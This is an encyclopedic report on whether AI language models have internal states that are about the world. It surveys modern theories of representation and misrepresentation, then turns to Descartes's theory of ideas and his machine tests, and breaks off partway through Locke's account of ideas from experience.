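# Whether AI systems represent the world: Descartes, Locke and the debate over machine intentionality

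## What it means to say that a machine represents something

Machine intentionality, a topic in the philosophy of mind and of artificial intelligence, concerns whether an artificial system's internal states can be about things outside it, as a person's belief about Paris is about Paris. Philosophers debated how minds do this long before the question arose for machines. René Descartes, writing between 1637 and 1649, held that an immaterial mind represents things through ideas that contain their objects, while John Locke, in 1690, held that it does so through ideas caused by experience. Neither wrote about machines that learn, but in the 2020s the debate has centred on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn mostly from text yet answer questions about cities, diseases and chess positions.

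Some researchers hold that a language model must contain something that stands for the things it writes about, while others hold that it contains only statistics about words. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey of the field, traces much of the disagreement to unstated assumptions about meaning, representation and other matters, so that two people who know the same system well can draw opposite conclusions from it. Much of the disagreement is about what the word "represent" means.

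### Carrying information and being wrong

The rings in a tree stump carry information about the age of the tree, and the height of the mercury in a thermometer carries information about the temperature. In both cases one state regularly occurs with another, which is called covariation, and anyone who knows the regularity can infer one from the other. A person can also learn about a city from a street map, but the map can be wrong about where the streets are, and it is hard to see how tree rings could be wrong about a tree's age.

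If a map of a town shows a bridge that doesn't exist, it is still a map of that town, but it misrepresents the town as having a bridge. Now suppose a drought interrupts a tree's growth and the tree lays down two rings in one year. Anyone who counts the rings to find the tree's age will overestimate it, but the mistake is in their inference, not in the rings. The rings are effects of what happened to the tree, including the drought, and they were never supposed to match anything.

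In *The Metaphysics of Information*, the American philosopher Fred Dretske argues that information must be true, whereas a representation can be false. False information is no more information than a decoy duck is a duck. If Judith says that she was at home on the night of the crime, she has represented herself as being at home even if she was elsewhere, but she has given information only if she was there. Dretske adds that a representation can also be true by luck, without carrying information. A stopped clock shows the right time twice a day, but it never carries information about the time because nobody could learn the time from it.

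A thermometer hung in direct sunlight will read several degrees above the temperature of the air. People call that reading wrong, but the mercury stands exactly where it should for a bulb that hot. The reading is an error only because somebody hung the thermometer there to measure the air. Covariation doesn't help decide what the mercury column is about, because the column varies with many things at once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, if a law tied temperature to atmospheric pressure, a thermometer would also carry information about pressure.

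A state can be wrong only if it has a standard that stays the same when the world fails to meet it, and covariation does not provide one. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, give the standard example of a brain state that occurs when a person sees a dog, but also when the person sees a horse in poor light. If the state is about whatever causes it, then it is about dogs-or-badly-lit-horses, and it was correct both times. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, make a similar point with glasses whose prisms flip the image that enters the eye. A person wearing them reaches left for a cup that is on the right. The visual system still carries as much information about the cup's position, measured as statistical dependence, as it did before. Measuring the amount of information therefore cannot reveal the error, because each position still produces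 its own distinct state.

In this report, "representation" means an internal state that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it, although maps and sentences, which are not internal, are representations too. A state misrepresents something when it represents it as other than it is. Theories of content try to explain what sets the standard of correctness, and most appeal to the function that evolution, learning or a designer has given the state.

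### Vehicle, content and aboutness

A representation has a vehicle, the physical or computational state that does the representing, and a content, which is what the representation is about and how it presents that thing as being. Dretske illustrates the distinction with two people who each say "My sister lives in Colorado". They make the same sounds but report different facts, because they are talking about different sisters. One of those facts could also be reported in other words, as "Fred's sister lives in Colorado". In a brain, the vehicle might be a pattern of firing neurons, and in a neural network it might be a pattern of numbers. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, the philosopher Frances Egan treats representations as having content and as being physical, which allows them to cause things to happen. A researcher who examines the inside of a network finds vehicles, or candidates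 for vehicles, but needs a further argument to show that they have content.

Philosophers call aboutness intentionality. Intentions to act are only one kind of state that has it; beliefs and hopes have it too. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, explain that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. They also show that aboutness would be an odd relation. Nobody can sit next to a person who does not exist, but many people have held beliefs about Poseidon, and chemists once held beliefs about phlogiston, a substance that turned out not to exist. A theory on which a state is always about its cause has to account for such beliefs.

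Much of the argument over whether machines represent things depends on the distinction between original and derived intentionality. A thing has original intentionality if it is about something in its own right, and derived intentionality if it is about something only because somebody uses or interprets it that way. The ink marks in "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" are about Napoleon because people who have beliefs about Napoleon use them to communicate. Resemblance without a user does not seem to be enough for representation. 1000-Word Philosophy (2014) gives the example of a slab of rock whose natural markings happen to match the layout of a town. It would be a stretch to say the slab represents the town, and no one would call a slight mismatch between them an error.

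Computers seem at first to be a clear case of derived intentionality. Dennett and Haugeland suggest imagining a computer that stores an encyclopedia and answers typed questions. Its answers are about Napoleon for the same reason that the printed volumes were. A chess program has internal states that stand for the position on the board, but people set it to play chess. Their most careful example is a device in an American vending machine that accepts quarters. A quarter puts the device into a certain state, and occasionally a worthless metal slug does too, which the owners count as an error. Panama's quarter-balboa coins of 1966 to 1984 came from American mints, on the stock used for quarters, and a standard machine cannot tell the two apart. If the device is moved to Panama, it works properly when it accepts a quarter-balboa, and an American quarter counts as a slug. What counts as an error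 has changed because the people around the device have different purposes, although nothing inside it has changed.

Many philosophers have concluded that no artifact could have original intentionality. Dennett and Haugeland call this a persuasive theme but "not really an argument", and they seem to be right that it isn't one. The vending machine example shows that one simple detector has no content apart from its use, but not that the same is true of a system whose states were shaped by a long course of learning. Much of the modern dispute is about whether that difference matters. Dennett himself would not draw a sharp line between people and artifacts. He thinks original intentionality is a product of natural selection, so people are in something like the position of the vending machine, with evolution in place of the owners.

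The sentences a language model prints have derived intentionality because they mean something to the people who read them, as any English sentence does. This leaves open whether anything inside the model is about something independently of any reader.

### Two doctrines with one name

Representationalism, in its broadest sense, is the view that a mind deals with the world through internal states that represent it. The early modern version is a view about knowledge. For Descartes and Locke, an idea is what is before the mind when it thinks or perceives. On the usual reading, a person who looks at a tree is directly aware of an idea and knows the tree through it. This raises the question of how anyone could check that their ideas match the things they represent.

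The modern version is a view about explanation. Egan states it as the claim that the human mind uses information and that its cognitive capacities are capacities to represent. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* sets out, to believe something is to stand in a certain relation to an internal state with that content, and to reason is to pass through a series of such states. The person need not be aware of the states themselves. One can accept all this and still deny that people perceive ideas rather than trees, and it is the modern version that carries over most easily to machines, since it does not require an inner observer. (A theory of consciousness also bears the name, as Macpherson (2014), in *Is the Sense-Data Theory a Representationalist Theory?*, describes; it explains what an experience is like by what the experience represents, and it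 is a separate matter.)

### The engineer's sense of the word

People who build neural networks use "representation" all the time, but in a much weaker sense. Landau and Keren define a representation in machine learning as any internal encoding of data that the model can compute with. When a network learns to sort photographs, its early layers may come to respond to edges and its later ones to parts of objects. Engineers call both sets of responses representations of the image. They ask whether an encoding is compact or helps with a new task, and they can answer those questions without settling what the encoding is about.

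Baker and colleagues, a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sort uses of the word "representation" by how much they require. On the loosest usage, any state that carries information about a thing represents it, so a person's heart rate represents how excited the person is. A stricter usage requires that the information be relevant to the system's goals or in a form the system could exploit. The signals that leave the eye depend on which object is in view, but a simple readout could identify the object only after several further stages of processing, so on this usage only the later stages represent it. A still stricter usage requires that the system actually use the state, so that tampering with the state would change what the system does. Baker and colleagues decline to rank these usages, which is sensible for research in general, since each suits some projects.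 But the loosest is no use for deciding whether machines represent, because any network that responds to its input at all would count as representing that input.

An argument can also shift from one sense to the other. The "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", which Minyoung Huh and colleagues put forward in 2024, proposes that AI models are converging on the structure of a single underlying reality. Huh and colleagues found that as models grow larger and better, they agree more closely on which inputs resemble which, even when one model handles images and another text. These measurements concern representations in the engineer's sense, but the conclusion depends on the philosopher's sense. Landau and Keren object that a match between two sets of encodings does not establish what either set is about.

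### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. The network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight, or strength, of the connection that carried it, adds up the products, and passes a result on to the next layer. The numbers computed at each layer are the network's activations. They change with the input, but the weights stay fixed after training.

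The model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and then, layer by layer, adjusts each list based on other tokens in the passage. After "The keys to the cabinet", for instance, it has to match the coming verb to "keys", not the nearer word "cabinet". It uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token. To write a longer text, it picks a likely token, adds it to the end and repeats the process.

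Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts tokens in a body of text and code, often trillions of words long, while a procedure adjusts its weights to reduce its errors. The resulting model can continue a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers train it further on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked. They also train recent models to succeed at tasks such as mathematical problems.

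### Three questions that run together

People arguing about AI systems often confuse three questions: whether the system represents anything, whether it represents the world or only text, and whether representing something amounts to understanding it.

The fact that a language model is trained to predict tokens does not show that it represents nothing. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy, because it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. A model that reliably writes "The keys to the cabinet are" may well have an internal state that stands for the plural subject. Researchers can look for such a state by training a probe, a small classifier that reads a given feature off the activations. They can also intervene, deliberately changing the activations to see whether the verb changes. Millière and Buckner do not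 think that passing both tests is enough, since neither supplies a standard of correctness, by which the state could count as right or wrong. They look for that standard in training, which selected the activations for their contribution to good predictions. Researchers can then test for error. When the model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, they can check whether its activations register the subject as plural, and whether correcting the activations corrects the verb.

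Being plural, however, is a property of words, so a model could track it perfectly without having any state that stood for keys. Grounding is whatever connects a symbol or an internal state to the thing it is about. For a model that has learned from text alone, this connection is at best indirect, because people dealt with real keys and wrote about them, and the model learned from what they wrote. It is disputed whether such an indirect connection is enough, and whether learning to predict text could ever give a state the function of tracking keys rather than the word "keys".

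Understanding seems to require more than representation. A frog has brain cells that respond to small dark moving spots and help trigger its strike at prey. Many researchers are content to say that the frog represents its prey, without meaning that it understands what an insect is. One further step that philosophers discuss for language models is belief, which is usually taken to require some stability. A model may have a state that stands for the capital of a country and still give a different answer when someone rewords the question, and it is debatable whether anything that shifts so easily is a belief.

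## Descartes, 1637–1649: ideas in a mind separate from matter

The narrator of Descartes's *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641) rejects every belief he can find a reason to doubt, then tries to rebuild his knowledge from what is left. By the start of the Third Meditation, he is certain of little more than that he exists and thinks. A powerful God might be deceiving him about the rest, so he cannot yet say whether there is an earth or a sky. But he is sure that he has ideas of them, and he asks what those ideas are and where they could have come from. The book appeared with objections from other philosophers and Descartes's replies, and parts of his theory of ideas are clearest in the replies.

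### Formal and objective reality

The narrator observes that some of his thoughts are like images of things, and he reserves the word "idea" for these. The comparison is loose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Theory of Ideas* points out that the Latin means ideas are "as it were" images, and that an idea of God or of cold is not a picture. Fears, wishes and judgements contain an idea plus something more, such as the act of affirming it. An idea considered by itself cannot strictly be false, since someone who imagines a chimera really is imagining one. The narrator can go wrong when he judges that an idea matches something outside him.

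Descartes considers each idea both as an act of thinking and as the presentation of something. As an act of thinking, an idea has formal reality, which is the reality anything has by actually existing, and all ideas have it equally. As the presentation of something, it has objective reality, which differs between ideas. (Descartes uses "objective" in almost the reverse of its modern sense. A thing exists objectively in the mind when it is an object of thought.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an idea to Socrates' reflection in a mirror, which needs the mirror to exist but is an image of Socrates. This is close to the distinction between vehicle and content, except that objective reality comes in degrees. An idea of an infinite substance has more objective reality than an idea of a finite substance, such as a stone, which has more than an idea of a property, such as a shape.

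The degrees matter because Descartes holds that a cause must have at least as much reality as its effect. He extends this principle to what ideas present, so the cause of an idea must have at least as much formal reality as the idea has objective reality. The narrator could be the source of his idea of a stone, because he too is a finite substance, but not of his idea of an infinite God. He therefore concludes that God exists.

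Johannes Caterus, the Dutch theologian who wrote the first set of objections, replied that being thought of is only a label attached to a thing, and that a label needs no cause. Descartes agreed that thinking about the sun does not change it, but his question was about the idea of the sun. Suppose someone has an idea of a very intricate machine. They might have got it by seeing such a machine, by knowing a great deal of mechanics, or by being clever enough to invent it. Calling the idea an operation of the intellect would not explain its intricacy, because the idea of a wheelbarrow is also an operation of the intellect. This is a good reply to Caterus, but it supports the demand for an explanation better than it supports the proof of God, which also requires that reality come in degrees and that no cause can produce an idea of something more real than itself.

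### Two ideas of the sun

The narrator sorts his ideas by where they seem to come from. Some seem innate, such as his understanding of what thought and truth are. Others are adventitious, meaning they seem to come from outside, as when he hears a noise or feels the heat of a fire. He has invented others, such as his ideas of sirens and hippogriffs. The sorting is provisional, since for all he knows at this stage every idea has the same source. He is inclined to trust adventitious ideas because they come whether he wants them or not, but the ideas he has in dreams come that way too, without anything outside him producing them.

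The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Descartes's reply to the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes that to have an innate idea is to have the faculty of summoning it up. A newborn can therefore have an innate idea of God without thinking about God. In 1648 Descartes went further and argued that even ideas of pains, colours and sounds are innate in a sense. He reasoned that motions in the brain do not resemble these ideas and transfer nothing to the mind, so the mind must form the ideas through a capacity of its own when the motions occur. Locke rejected innate ideas and traced the mind's materials to experience.

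Descartes argues that even if an idea comes from an outside thing, it need not resemble that thing. His example is two ideas of the sun. One seems to come through the senses and presents the sun as very small. The other, which he draws from astronomical reasoning, presents it as several times larger than the earth. They cannot both resemble the sun, and reason persuades him that the idea that seems to come directly from it resembles it less. A direct causal connection therefore does not guarantee that an idea is accurate.

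### Signs that do not resemble their causes

If sensory ideas can be so unlike their causes, something other than likeness must explain how they inform anyone about the world. Descartes had already addressed this problem in *Optics* (1637). Light forms a picture at the back of the eye, and he thought this picture passed into the brain, still bearing some resemblance to the object. He argued that the movements that make up the picture act on the soul, and that nature has arranged for them to give it certain sensations. The resemblance could help only if there were "other eyes" inside the brain to look at the picture. A person struck in the eye sees flashes in the dark because the blow moves the fibres of the optic nerve as a bright light would, and the same force applied to the ear might produce a sound.

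Earlier in the same work, Descartes points out that an engraving in perspective often represents a circle better by an oval than by another circle. Ben-Yami discusses this passage in *The Development of Descartes' Idea of Representation by Correspondence* (2023), and argues that Descartes was the first to hold that a perception can represent an object by corresponding to it without resembling it, and that he took the idea from his own mathematics. In notes of 1619–1620, Descartes described a compass with two arms and a set of sliding rulers that form a chain of similar triangles. If the first length marked off from the hinge is 1 and the second is x, the next two are x² and x³. To solve x³ = x + 2, one opens the arms until the length x³ exceeds the length x by 2, and then measures x. The lengths do not look like numbers, but the relations among them match those among the numbers, so adjusting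 the compass solves the equation.

Perception works similarly on this view. Descartes infers from the variety of colours, smells and tastes he perceives that bodies vary correspondingly, though perhaps nothing in them resembles what he senses. It would follow that a pattern of activations in a neural network need not look like a city to represent one. This inference is modern, but it does not depend on anything Descartes believed about the soul.

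### How a signal can be wrong

Correspondence does not explain error, since a signal can correspond to the wrong thing. In the Sixth Meditation, Descartes explains errors of the senses by comparing the nerve between the foot and the brain to a cord. Pulling the cord at the foot moves the brain, and the mind feels a pain in the foot. Pulling it halfway up the leg moves the brain in exactly the same way, so the person feels pain in a foot that is unhurt. God could have made this motion represent itself, or an event somewhere along the leg. But an injured foot is its usual cause, and a pain in the foot is the sensation most useful for keeping the body healthy. Frequency and usefulness thus determine what the signal represents, and it misleads on the rare occasions when its cause lies elsewhere. Some modern theories of content are similar, with natural selection or learning in place of God.

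Descartes does not extend this standard to machines. A badly made clock obeys the laws of nature as strictly as a good one, and to call it faulty is only to compare it with the clock its maker wanted. He treats the human body the same way when he considers it as a machine without a mind. In dropsy, a disease in which fluid collects in the body, the patient's throat is dry although drinking would do harm. If the body is considered only as a machine, the dry throat is no more an error than the clock's bad timekeeping. He finds genuine error only in the whole person, because the mind joined to that body feels thirsty when it should not. On this view, a machine's states could be wrong only by somebody else's standard, which is close to the modern notion of derived intentionality.

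Descartes places falsity in judgements, but he adds that an idea can itself be "materially" false if it represents what is nothing as if it were something. His ideas of heat and cold are so unclear that he cannot tell whether cold is a real quality or only the absence of heat. If cold is an absence, an idea that presents it as something real is materially false.

The French theologian Antoine Arnauld thought that this confused ideas with judgements. By Descartes's own account, the idea of cold is cold itself as it exists in the intellect. If cold is an absence, an idea that presents something positive cannot be an idea of cold. It is a true idea of something else, and the mistake is judging that it is an idea of cold. Arnauld also asked what could cause the idea's positive content. Descartes had said that such ideas come from nothing, but he also held that nothing comes from nothing.

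Descartes replied that he called the idea false only because its obscurity gives the judgement material for error. He could not tell whether it presented anything outside his senses. He added that people often refer a confused idea to something other than what it is really an idea of. For example, the idea of cold may really be of a sensation, which they mistake for a quality in things. The idea's obscurity, he said, has no real cause and comes only from the imperfection of his nature. This answers the question about causes, but it weakens his claim that the idea is false, because an idea that merely tempts someone into a false judgement has not itself misrepresented anything. Arnauld had found a general difficulty. If an idea is about whatever it presents, it can never present its object wrongly. An account of misrepresentation has to separate what an idea is about from how the idea presents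 it, and Descartes does this only in passing.

### Whether ideas stand between the mind and the world

Scholars disagree about whether Descartes thought that people perceive ideas or perceive things through ideas. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Representationalist interpretation, the immediate object of awareness is always something in the mind, such as an idea that stands for the sun. On the Direct Realist interpretation, which Steven Nadler defended in 1989, the idea is an act of the mind directed at the sun itself, and only imaginary things such as Pegasus are purely mental objects.

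Both sides can appeal to the reply to Caterus, where Descartes writes that the idea of the sun is the sun itself existing in the intellect, not as it exists in the sky but as objects normally exist in the intellect. "The sun itself" suggests that there is no third thing between the mind and the sun. But Descartes also says there that the idea never exists outside the intellect, whereas the sun in the sky does. In 2002 Paul Hoffman proposed that the same sun exists in two ways, in the sky and in the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the sun would then have to be an idea, since Descartes gives objective reality only to ideas.

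The text does not seem to settle which interpretation is right. The question matters for machines because only the Representationalist interpretation seems to need an inner observer. The remark in the *Optics* about "other eyes" rules out an observer of pictures in the brain, but not a soul that is aware of ideas.

### The argument that mind and body are distinct

Descartes's main argument in the Sixth Meditation starts from the premise that God can make anything Descartes clearly and distinctly understands, just as he understands it. If he can clearly and distinctly understand one thing without another, God could make either exist alone, so they are two things. He has a clear and distinct idea of himself as a thing that thinks and is not extended (takes up no space), and another of body as a thing that is extended and does not think. He concludes that he is distinct from his body and could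 exist without it. He also argues, more briefly, that any body can be divided, whereas he finds no parts in his mind. Losing a foot would take nothing away from his mind, and the same mind wills, senses and understands.

Arnauld objected with the example of a triangle drawn inside a semicircle. A person may know for certain that the triangle has a right angle and still doubt that the square of its longest side equals the sum of the squares of the other two. It doesn't follow that God could make such a triangle without that equality. The person's understanding is clear but incomplete, because it leaves out something that belongs to the triangle by nature. Likewise, Arnauld suggested, a thinking thing might be an extended thing with a special power of thought, and someone who attends only to that power will not notice that the thing is extended.

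Descartes answered that the Pythagorean equality is a property of the triangle, not a thing that could exist by itself, as a mind or a body can. He added that nobody who understands the triangle distinctly can deny the equality, but he can deny every bodily property of his mind and still understand it as complete. The two cases do differ if his understanding of the mind is as complete as he thought. Arnauld doubted that it was, and someone who had overlooked the mind's dependence on the brain would have the same sense of completeness. Arnauld also noted that the power of thought seems dormant in infants and extinct in the mad, as if it depended on bodily organs. Descartes replied that the body's ability to impede thought does not show that the body produces it. This is true, but that ability does not show that thought is independent of the body either.

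### What the deceiver leaves in place

Two easily confused claims in the *Meditations* bear on machines. The first is that only an immaterial thing can think. If so, no machine thinks, however it is built, because a machine is an extended thing with parts. God might join a mind to a machine, as Descartes believed God had joined one to the human body, but then the mind would do the thinking.

The other claim is that an idea keeps its content when its object is missing. The narrator who doubts that there is a sky still has an idea of a sky, even if a deceiver has removed the whole outer world. This claim does not depend on what the thinker is made of, so it could be true of a brain, or of a computer whose internal states stayed the same while somebody replaced its surroundings. Later internalists about content hold something like it without believing in immaterial minds. The claim does not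 show that any computer's states have content, because it does not explain how a state comes to have content.

Under Descartes's causal principle, the content of some ideas still depends on something outside the thinker. Even a deceiver could not give the narrator his idea of God if God did not exist. Ideas of bodies need only a cause with enough reality, and until the Sixth Meditation the narrator allows that he might be that cause himself. He then argues that these ideas come against his will, that God has given him a strong inclination to believe that bodies produce them, and that he has no means of discovering otherwise. God would therefore be a deceiver if the ideas came from anything else. God's goodness, rather than the content of the ideas, guarantees that bodies exist.

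Many scholars find a stricter condition in the text, although they disagree about how to formulate it in full. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that an idea whose content does not derive from other ideas represents a thing only if its objective reality originates in the formal reality of that thing. If a deceiver and not the sun produced the narrator's idea, it would not be an idea of the sun, however much it seemed like one. This condition fits poorly with the suggestion that his ideas of bodies might all come from himself. One way to ease the conflict is to say that the deceiver would change which thing, if any, the idea is about, but not what it presents, such as a small bright disc.

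The causal principle also bears on language models. Descartes allows that one idea may come from another, but the series must end in a cause that actually has the reality that the idea only presents. A model's descriptions of Paris trace back through what people wrote to the city itself. This explains where the detail could have come from, but it does not show that the model's own states are about Paris.

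### Two tests for a machine

The argument from clear and distinct ideas excludes thinking machines without anyone having to examine one. Four years earlier, in *A Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes had also argued from what machines could do. He needed a demanding test because he thought mechanism could do a great deal. Arnauld found it incredible that a sheep could run from a wolf without a soul. Descartes replied that when people fall, they throw out their hands without guidance from reason, and that they can walk and even sing without attending to it. He thought light from the wolf could set off the sheep's flight in the same way.

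In the *Discourse*, Descartes imagines a machine built to look and move like a person. He allows that it might utter words when touched, and could ask what somebody wants if touched in one place and cry out that it is being hurt if touched in another. But he denies that it could arrange words in different ways to answer the meaning of whatever people say to it, as even the dullest human beings can. The test was meant to show whether the words express thought. He argues that a parrot can pronounce words but cannot use them to say what it thinks, whereas people born deaf and mute invent signs to express their thoughts.

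Descartes's other test is general competence. A machine might do some things better than any person, as a clock keeps better time, but it would fail at others, and those failures would reveal that it acts from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge. The test was meant to keep people from taking skill at one task as a sign of reason. Reason, he writes, is a universal instrument that serves in every kind of situation, while a machine needs a particular arrangement for each action. He concludes that it is "morally impossible" (impossible for all practical purposes) for a machine to have enough arrangements to act in all the circumstances of life as reason enables people to.

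### The language test and language models

Philosophy Now's *Rescuing Mind from the Machines* presents language models as the latest version of Descartes's problem of how to tell whether something that looks and moves like a human being has a mind. Language models cast doubt on the solution Descartes believed he had found. They answer questions on a vast range of subjects, in sentences that nobody arranged in advance, and they usually respond to the sense of what a person has written. Descartes thought no machine could do this because he assumed it would need a separate arrangement of its parts for each response, but a neural network uses the same weights for all of its answers.

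Models sometimes contradict themselves when someone rewords a question, but this seems to be weak support for Descartes's prediction, because he set the standard at the dullest human beings, who also contradict themselves. His competence test is harder to judge because it covers all the circumstances of life, including physical ones, and a program that only produces text does not attempt most of those.

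Descartes's argument does not prove that language models think. He could infer a mind from conversation only because he believed that no mechanism could converse. If a mechanism can, the inference loses its main premise, and fluent conversation is no longer evidence of anything immaterial. Descartes could still conclude that the model has a mind only if he supposed that God had joined a soul to the computer. Someone who believes that matter can think could accept that conclusion without supposing a soul, but would need another reason to believe that conversation requires thought.

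People divide in much the same way over the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) distinguishes three views: that language models have passed and so show signs of thinking, that they have passed but are not intelligent, and that they have not passed. A verdict on Turing's test does not directly apply to Descartes's, because a machine could fool a judge for a few minutes by keeping to safe topics, whereas Descartes asked for an apt reply to anything anyone might say.

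Descartes could be certain of his own mind by reflection, but he relied on speech to tell another person from a well-made automaton. If a mechanism can converse, he would need another reason to credit other people with minds, such as the likeness between their bodies and his own.

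## Locke, 1690: ideas that come from experience

Descartes relied on speech to tell which creatures have minds, but John Locke thought speech was neither necessary nor enough. He observed that parrots can learn to pronounce words and still have no language. He also mocked philosophers who were certain that dogs and elephants do not think, although these animals give every sign of thinking except saying so. Locke held that language requires words to stand for ideas in the speaker's mind, and that no human mind has any ideas until experience supplies them.

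Locke's *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding*, dated 1690, has four books. Project Gutenberg's 2004 edition has the two on ideas in Volume I and the two on words and knowledge in Volume 2. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Locke*, Locke adopted and transformed Descartes's "way of ideas". He had already read the chemist Robert Boyle, who explained the world as matter in motion, and his work with the scientists at Oxford made him critical of Descartes's rationalism.

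### No ideas before experience

Descartes counted the idea of God as innate. Locke replies that if God had stamped any idea on human minds, it would surely have been a clear idea of himself. But children acquire that idea late, and people who share a name for God have very different ideas of him. Defenders of innateness also argued that certain statements are innate because everyone accepts them on first understanding them. Locke gives the example of a person born blind who will have his cataracts treated tomorrow. Once he can see, he will agree at once that the sun is bright and saffron is yellow, but nobody would infer that he was born with ideas of the sun and of yellow.

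Locke's most general argument concerns memory. An idea that someone is not thinking of now can be in their mind only if they can remember it, and remembering something means being aware of having perceived it before. So if there were innate ideas, people should sometimes recall one they never got from experience and recognise it as familiar, and Locke says he would like to meet someone who has done so.

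This argument works against ideas that are stored in the mind from birth. It is weaker against Descartes's view of innate ideas as faculties, because Locke grants that people are born with faculties. But Descartes thought the faculty supplies the content of an idea, while Locke thought it has to receive that content. Locke compares the mind to a mirror, which cannot refuse or alter the images that objects produce in it.

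### What experience supplies

Locke asks his readers to suppose that the mind begins as "white paper, void of all characters". Experience gives it ideas in two ways. In sensation, objects act on the senses and produce ideas such as yellow, cold and sweet. In reflection, the mind notices its own operations, such as doubting and willing, and so gains ideas of them.

Some of these ideas are simple, meaning that they cannot be broken down into other ideas. A person holding a piece of ice feels its coldness and hardness together, but the two ideas are as distinct as the smell and whiteness of a lily. The mind can combine simple ideas into complex ones, such as the idea of gold as a yellow, heavy body that melts. But it cannot invent a new simple idea, and Locke invites anyone who doubts this to imagine a taste they have never experienced. He thinks a small stock of simple ideas is enough, and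 compares it to the twenty-four letters from which people make all their words.

Locke also ties ideas to consciousness. He holds that having ideas and perceiving are the same thing, and he finds it hard to conceive that anything could think without being conscious of it. He therefore rejects the Cartesian view that the soul never stops thinking, even in dreamless sleep. Perception also requires the mind to notice the effect on a sense organ. Someone deep in thought may not hear a sound that affects the ear in the usual way, and if the mind took no notice, fire would burn a human body just as it burns a log. By this standard, a computer's internal state would not be an idea merely because something outside the computer had caused it. Most modern theories of representation do not require consciousness.

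### Which ideas resemble things

Locke distinguishes an idea, which is in the mind, from a quality, which is a thing's power to produce an idea. A snowball has the power to produce the ideas of white, cold and round. But he thinks the snowball is really round in a way that it is not really white.

Roundness is a primary quality. The primary qualities are solidity, extension, shape, number, and motion or rest, and every body has them, however small it is. If someone divides a grain of wheat until the parts are too small to see, each part still has a shape and takes up space. Colours, sounds, tastes, smells and warmth are secondary qualities. In the object, they are only powers to produce sensations, and these powers depend on the size, shape and motion of its tiny parts. Locke concludes that ideas of primary qualities resemble something in bodies and ideas of secondary qualities do not.

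Locke argues for this partly from examples. A fire that warms a person at one distance causes pain when the person moves closer. Nobody thinks the pain is in the fire, so Locke asks why anyone should think the warmth is, when the fire produces both in the same way. He also explains why the same water can feel cold to one hand and warm to the other. Suppose warmth in the hand is a motion of its small parts. If the parts of the water move faster than those of one hand and slower than those of the other, the water will speed up the motion in one hand and slow it down in the other. Shape does not vary in this way, he says, since nothing feels square to one hand and round to the other.

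The explanation gives good reason to think that bodies have shapes and motions but not warmth as people feel it. It gives less reason to think that an idea of a square is like a square, and George Berkeley later objected that an idea can resemble only another idea. But Locke's account of representation does not depend entirely on resemblance, because he needs another relation to connect ideas of secondary qualities to the world.

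### How ideas can agree with things

In Book IV, Locke raises an objection to his own definition of knowledge as perceiving that ideas agree or disagree with one another. If so, it is as certain that a harpy is not a centaur as that a square is not a circle, and a fanatic's visions are as good as a sober man's reasoning. Locke answers that knowledge is real only so far as ideas conform to things. He then asks how a mind that "perceives nothing but its own ideas" could know that its ideas conform to things.

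Locke argues that simple ideas must come from things acting on the mind in a natural way, because the mind cannot make them itself. They are regular effects of those things, and they conform to things by corresponding to the powers that produce them. The idea of whiteness corresponds to whatever in bodies produces it, so people can use it to pick out white things, even though nothing in the bodies resembles it. Locke adds that God ordained that things should produce these perceptions, and that this is "all the conformity which is intended". Modern covariation theories of content have a similar starting point.

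The argument shows at most that simple ideas have some cause outside the mind. Descartes's deceiver would be such a cause, and could produce the ideas as regularly as bodies do. Elsewhere in Book IV, Locke replies to sceptics that everyone notices the difference between seeing the sun by day and thinking of it at night, and between dreaming of being in a fire and actually being in one. If somebody insists that it might all be a dream, Locke answers that reasoning would then be useless, and that pleasure and pain still follow from contact with what seem to be objects. He thinks this gives people as much certainty as their happiness or misery requires. It gives them a good practical reason to avoid fires, but it does not rule out a deceiver. Locke does not claim complete certainty here, since he ranks this knowledge of particular things above probability but below intuition and proof.

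Locke's account also seems to leave no way for a simple idea to be wrong. If yellow walls regularly look white under a certain lamp, then they too have a power to produce the idea of white under that lamp, and the idea seems to correspond to that power as well. The brain state that occurs in response to dogs, and to horses in poor light, raises the same problem. Locke could reply that God intended the idea to mark white things, not yellow walls under unusual lamps. The standard would then depend on what the idea is for, much as Descartes thought that a pain in the foot is meant to signal an injured foot. But when Locke discusses conformity, he does not explain mistakes this way.

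Locke has a clearer account of error for complex ideas. An idea of a substance, such as gold, is supposed to copy something in nature, so it is wrong if it combines qualities that do not occur together. The mind makes ideas such as triangle and perjury as patterns, not copies, and Locke observes that what is "not designed to represent anything but itself" cannot represent wrongly. Mathematical proofs about triangles are therefore true of any real triangle, whether or not exact triangles exist. The idea of a harpy would not lead to real knowledge of animals, because nobody has observed its qualities together in one animal. This answers the objection about the fanatic, but only if simple ideas conform to things, since people rely on simple ideas to discover which qualities occur together.

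### Whether Locke shuts the mind behind its ideas

Many readers have thought that Locke made his own question unanswerable. If the mind perceives only ideas, it can never compare them with things, and Thomas Reid later made this a general objection to theories of ideas. Lowe (1995), in *Routledge Philosophy Guidebook to Locke Essay*, distinguishes the traditional interpretation, on which ideas are inner objects that the mind perceives, from an "adverbialist" one, on which to have an idea of red is to perceive in a certain way. A waltz is a way of dancing rather than a separate object, and similarly, someone who has an idea of a red ball need not be looking at anything except the ball.

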